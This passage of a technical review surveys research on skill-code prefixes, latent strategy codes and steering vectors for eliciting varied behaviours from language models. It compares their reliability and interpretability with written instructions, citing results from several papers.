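The other assumption is more doubtful. It requires that whenever a code changes the responses to a question, its success rate also changes, by at least η times as much. With five codes that never produce the same response, the theorem guarantees that they remove 33% of the remaining failures if η is 0.5, but only 1.6% if η is 0.1. If one code makes the model answer in Spanish and another in English, and both are right equally often, η is 0 and there is no guarantee. This happened in practice, and is like a robot learning skills that differ only by a small knee angle.

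### What the strategies turned out to be

In an appendix on interpretability, Shah and colleagues describe the responses of one Llama model trained with the code reward:

| Code | Typical response | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chaotic, with remarks about itself | 54.6% |
| 2 | Clean, step by step | 75.2% |
| 3 | Narrative, restating the problem first | 79.2% |
| 4 | Very long | 76.4% |
| 5 | Similar to code 2 | 72.2% |

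A Qwen model instead learned codes for answering in Spanish, in Chinese and in the style of a computer program.

These descriptions mostly concern style and include no differences in mathematical approach. Likewise, in the paper's main example, two of Qwen's strategies solve a laundry problem with the same three calculations, except that one introduces letters for the unknown amounts. The researchers wrote the descriptions themselves and did not test whether other readers would agree with them. Codes 2 and 5 appear to be near-duplicates, and code 1 seems useful mainly as something to avoid.

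The researchers tried to reward differences in meaning by comparing numerical summaries of whole responses, but this often made training unstable. They say they did not set out to produce interpretable strategies, and that asking the model for algebra or geometry would be a more efficient way to get them.

### Keeping one strategy across problems

Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, set a stricter standard by requiring that a code select the same procedure on different problems. Their method starts with a model that already uses several procedures and tries to add a code that controls which one the model uses, without changing its overall mix of responses.

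Standard training fails at this because the model already reproduces its own responses perfectly without a code. Ignoring the code is therefore optimal, and the model already does so when training starts. Altabaa and Lafferty counter this by giving more weight to tokens that the original model finds hard to predict, since these are often the points where one procedure departs from another. In the simplest version, a token with a probability of 0.5 gets about 69 times as much weight as one with a probability of 0.99. Reversing the weights made the codes less consistent.

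To test consistency, the researchers drew a code for one problem, reused it on a related one and checked whether the model followed the same procedure. Their method produced codes that carried over in this way, but standard training did not. When they trained on several families of tasks, however, the same code could mean different things for sorting and for adding numbers, so an operator would need a separate guide for each family. The tasks were also synthetic, with procedures that a program could recognise. It is unclear whether the method would work on open-ended questions, where people may disagree about what counts as the same strategy.

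### Steering vectors

A *steering vector* changes a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, whereas a prefix changes the model's input. Adding the vector at one layer shifts the activations in a fixed direction and can alter the response without retraining.

Engineers usually find such a vector by comparing examples with and without a trait they have chosen, such as politeness. In 2024, Andrew Mack and Alexander Turner introduced an unsupervised method, MELBO, which looks for vectors that have a large effect of any kind. If h is the activations at an early layer and f computes a later layer from them, MELBO roughly maximises

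‖f(h + v) − f(h)‖

while keeping the length of v fixed. It then searches for another vector at right angles to those already found. Whereas UpSkill trains the model to behave in new ways, MELBO searches for behaviours that a finished model can already produce.

However, a large internal change need not produce a new behaviour, and requiring steering vectors to have different directions doesn't guarantee different behaviours. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* starts from one MELBO vector that makes a model write code and finds more than 800 others, all at right angles to one another, with much the same effect.

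Later work has reduced the computation the search needs. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand calculate which small changes at the early layer have the largest effect at the later one, using about 15 runs of the model for each pair of layers. They use a Jacobian, as Latent Jacobian Steer does for a humanoid, but theirs relates two layers of a language model instead of codes and joints. The Jacobian is accurate only for small changes, and steering may need large ones.

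Another approach first trains the model to behave differently from the original, then looks for a vector that reproduces the change. In *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors*, this training produced 20 modified models, and for five of these models, a single vector closely reproduced the change. Only three vectors steered the model cleanly, making it ask more follow-up questions, preach more or show more empathy. All the tested vectors produced gibberish beyond a certain strength. One modified model became rude almost everywhere, but no single vector reproduced this, so a search for vectors alone would have missed it.

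### Whether people want the discovered directions

*Sampling Reveals Style* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether people would want such controls. Mallavarapu and Gu sampled 30 responses to the same prompt from a model, found the two directions in which its activations varied most, and had a second model name each direction from sample texts. They separately asked people which "magic sliders" they would like for that prompt.

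With a Qwen model, 72.8% of the discovered directions matched something people had requested. The two directions covered 43.6% of each person's requests on average. The maximum possible was 51.7%, because most people wanted more than two sliders. People who read texts from the two ends of each direction rated its label mostly or highly accurate 75.6% of the time. Repeating the search with new random samples usually found the same traits, with a rediscovery rate of 82.5%.

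These results are more encouraging than those in UpSkill's appendix, but the standard for a match was fairly loose (for example, "snarkiness" counted as "sarcasm"). People also judged labels they were given rather than naming the traits themselves. With an older DeepSeek model, only 35.3% of the directions matched, because its responses varied mainly in format. Mallavarapu and Gu did not test whether turning a slider further steadily strengthens the trait. In early trials, vectors made from chosen examples steered more strongly.

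Even those vectors can be unreliable. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues found in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) that the vectors' effects varied greatly from one input to the next and were often the opposite of those intended. An operator who has found an "empathy" direction would still need to check it on the kinds of request they care about.

### A code or a written instruction

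If an operator knows what they want, an instruction is usually better than a skill code. The operator can make it as specific as they like, and "Solve this by induction" will still make sense after the next training run. That run might change the behaviour that "Strategy 3" selects, for example to answering in Chinese.

Codes make the most sense when the operator wants variety but can't describe it. Shah and colleagues point out that the same five prefixes work on any question, so nobody has to know which five approaches suit it. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, which searches a model's activations for patterns of reasoning, similarly argues that many of these patterns are hard to define in words.

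Models may also fail to follow instructions that ask for a method they rarely use. In *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) give this as a reason to train models with prefixes. The researchers taught models two search methods for solving a number puzzle. For many puzzles, a model trained without prefixes used the same method in nearly every attempt, and balancing the training data only partly corrected this. With a prefix for each method, the operator could divide the attempts evenly. Training a separate model for each method worked even better. On puzzles that only one method could readily solve, it raised the success rate over 1,024 attempts by up to 20 points.

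Unlike UpSkill's codes, these prefixes relied on people labelling the two searches in advance. But Wu and colleagues also grouped unlabelled solutions automatically, based on how training on each one would change the model's weights. When the solutions came from two other models, the groups matched the source models almost perfectly. Prefixes based on such groups also improved results on ordinary mathematics data.

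Neither paper compares trained codes with written instructions in its main experiments. A fair test would give the same model five attempts at each question, using five codes in one condition, five instructions in another and no prefix in a third. The model could write the instructions itself, which would remove much of the work. Both papers used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Stronger models are probably better at following unusual instructions, so results from small models may overstate the advantage of codes.

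Working out what a code means after training may also become easier. *Mitigating Strategy-Selection Bias in Reasoning for More Effective Test-Time Scaling* (2025) merges identical steps from several responses into a tree and treats recurring chains of steps as strategies, which a person can read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains models to describe activations in words. An engineer could apply either method to the responses generated under each code, though a fluent description could still be wrong.

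For UpSkill's main use, the operator doesn't need to know what the codes mean. The model answers once with each of the five codes, and a program checks the answers and keeps any that pass. Without this program, someone has to choose among the five responses or take the most common answer. Compared with the best ordinary run, UpSkill raised the accuracy of the most common answer from 66.4% to 75.2% for Qwen but lowered it from 87.8% to 81.6% for Llama.
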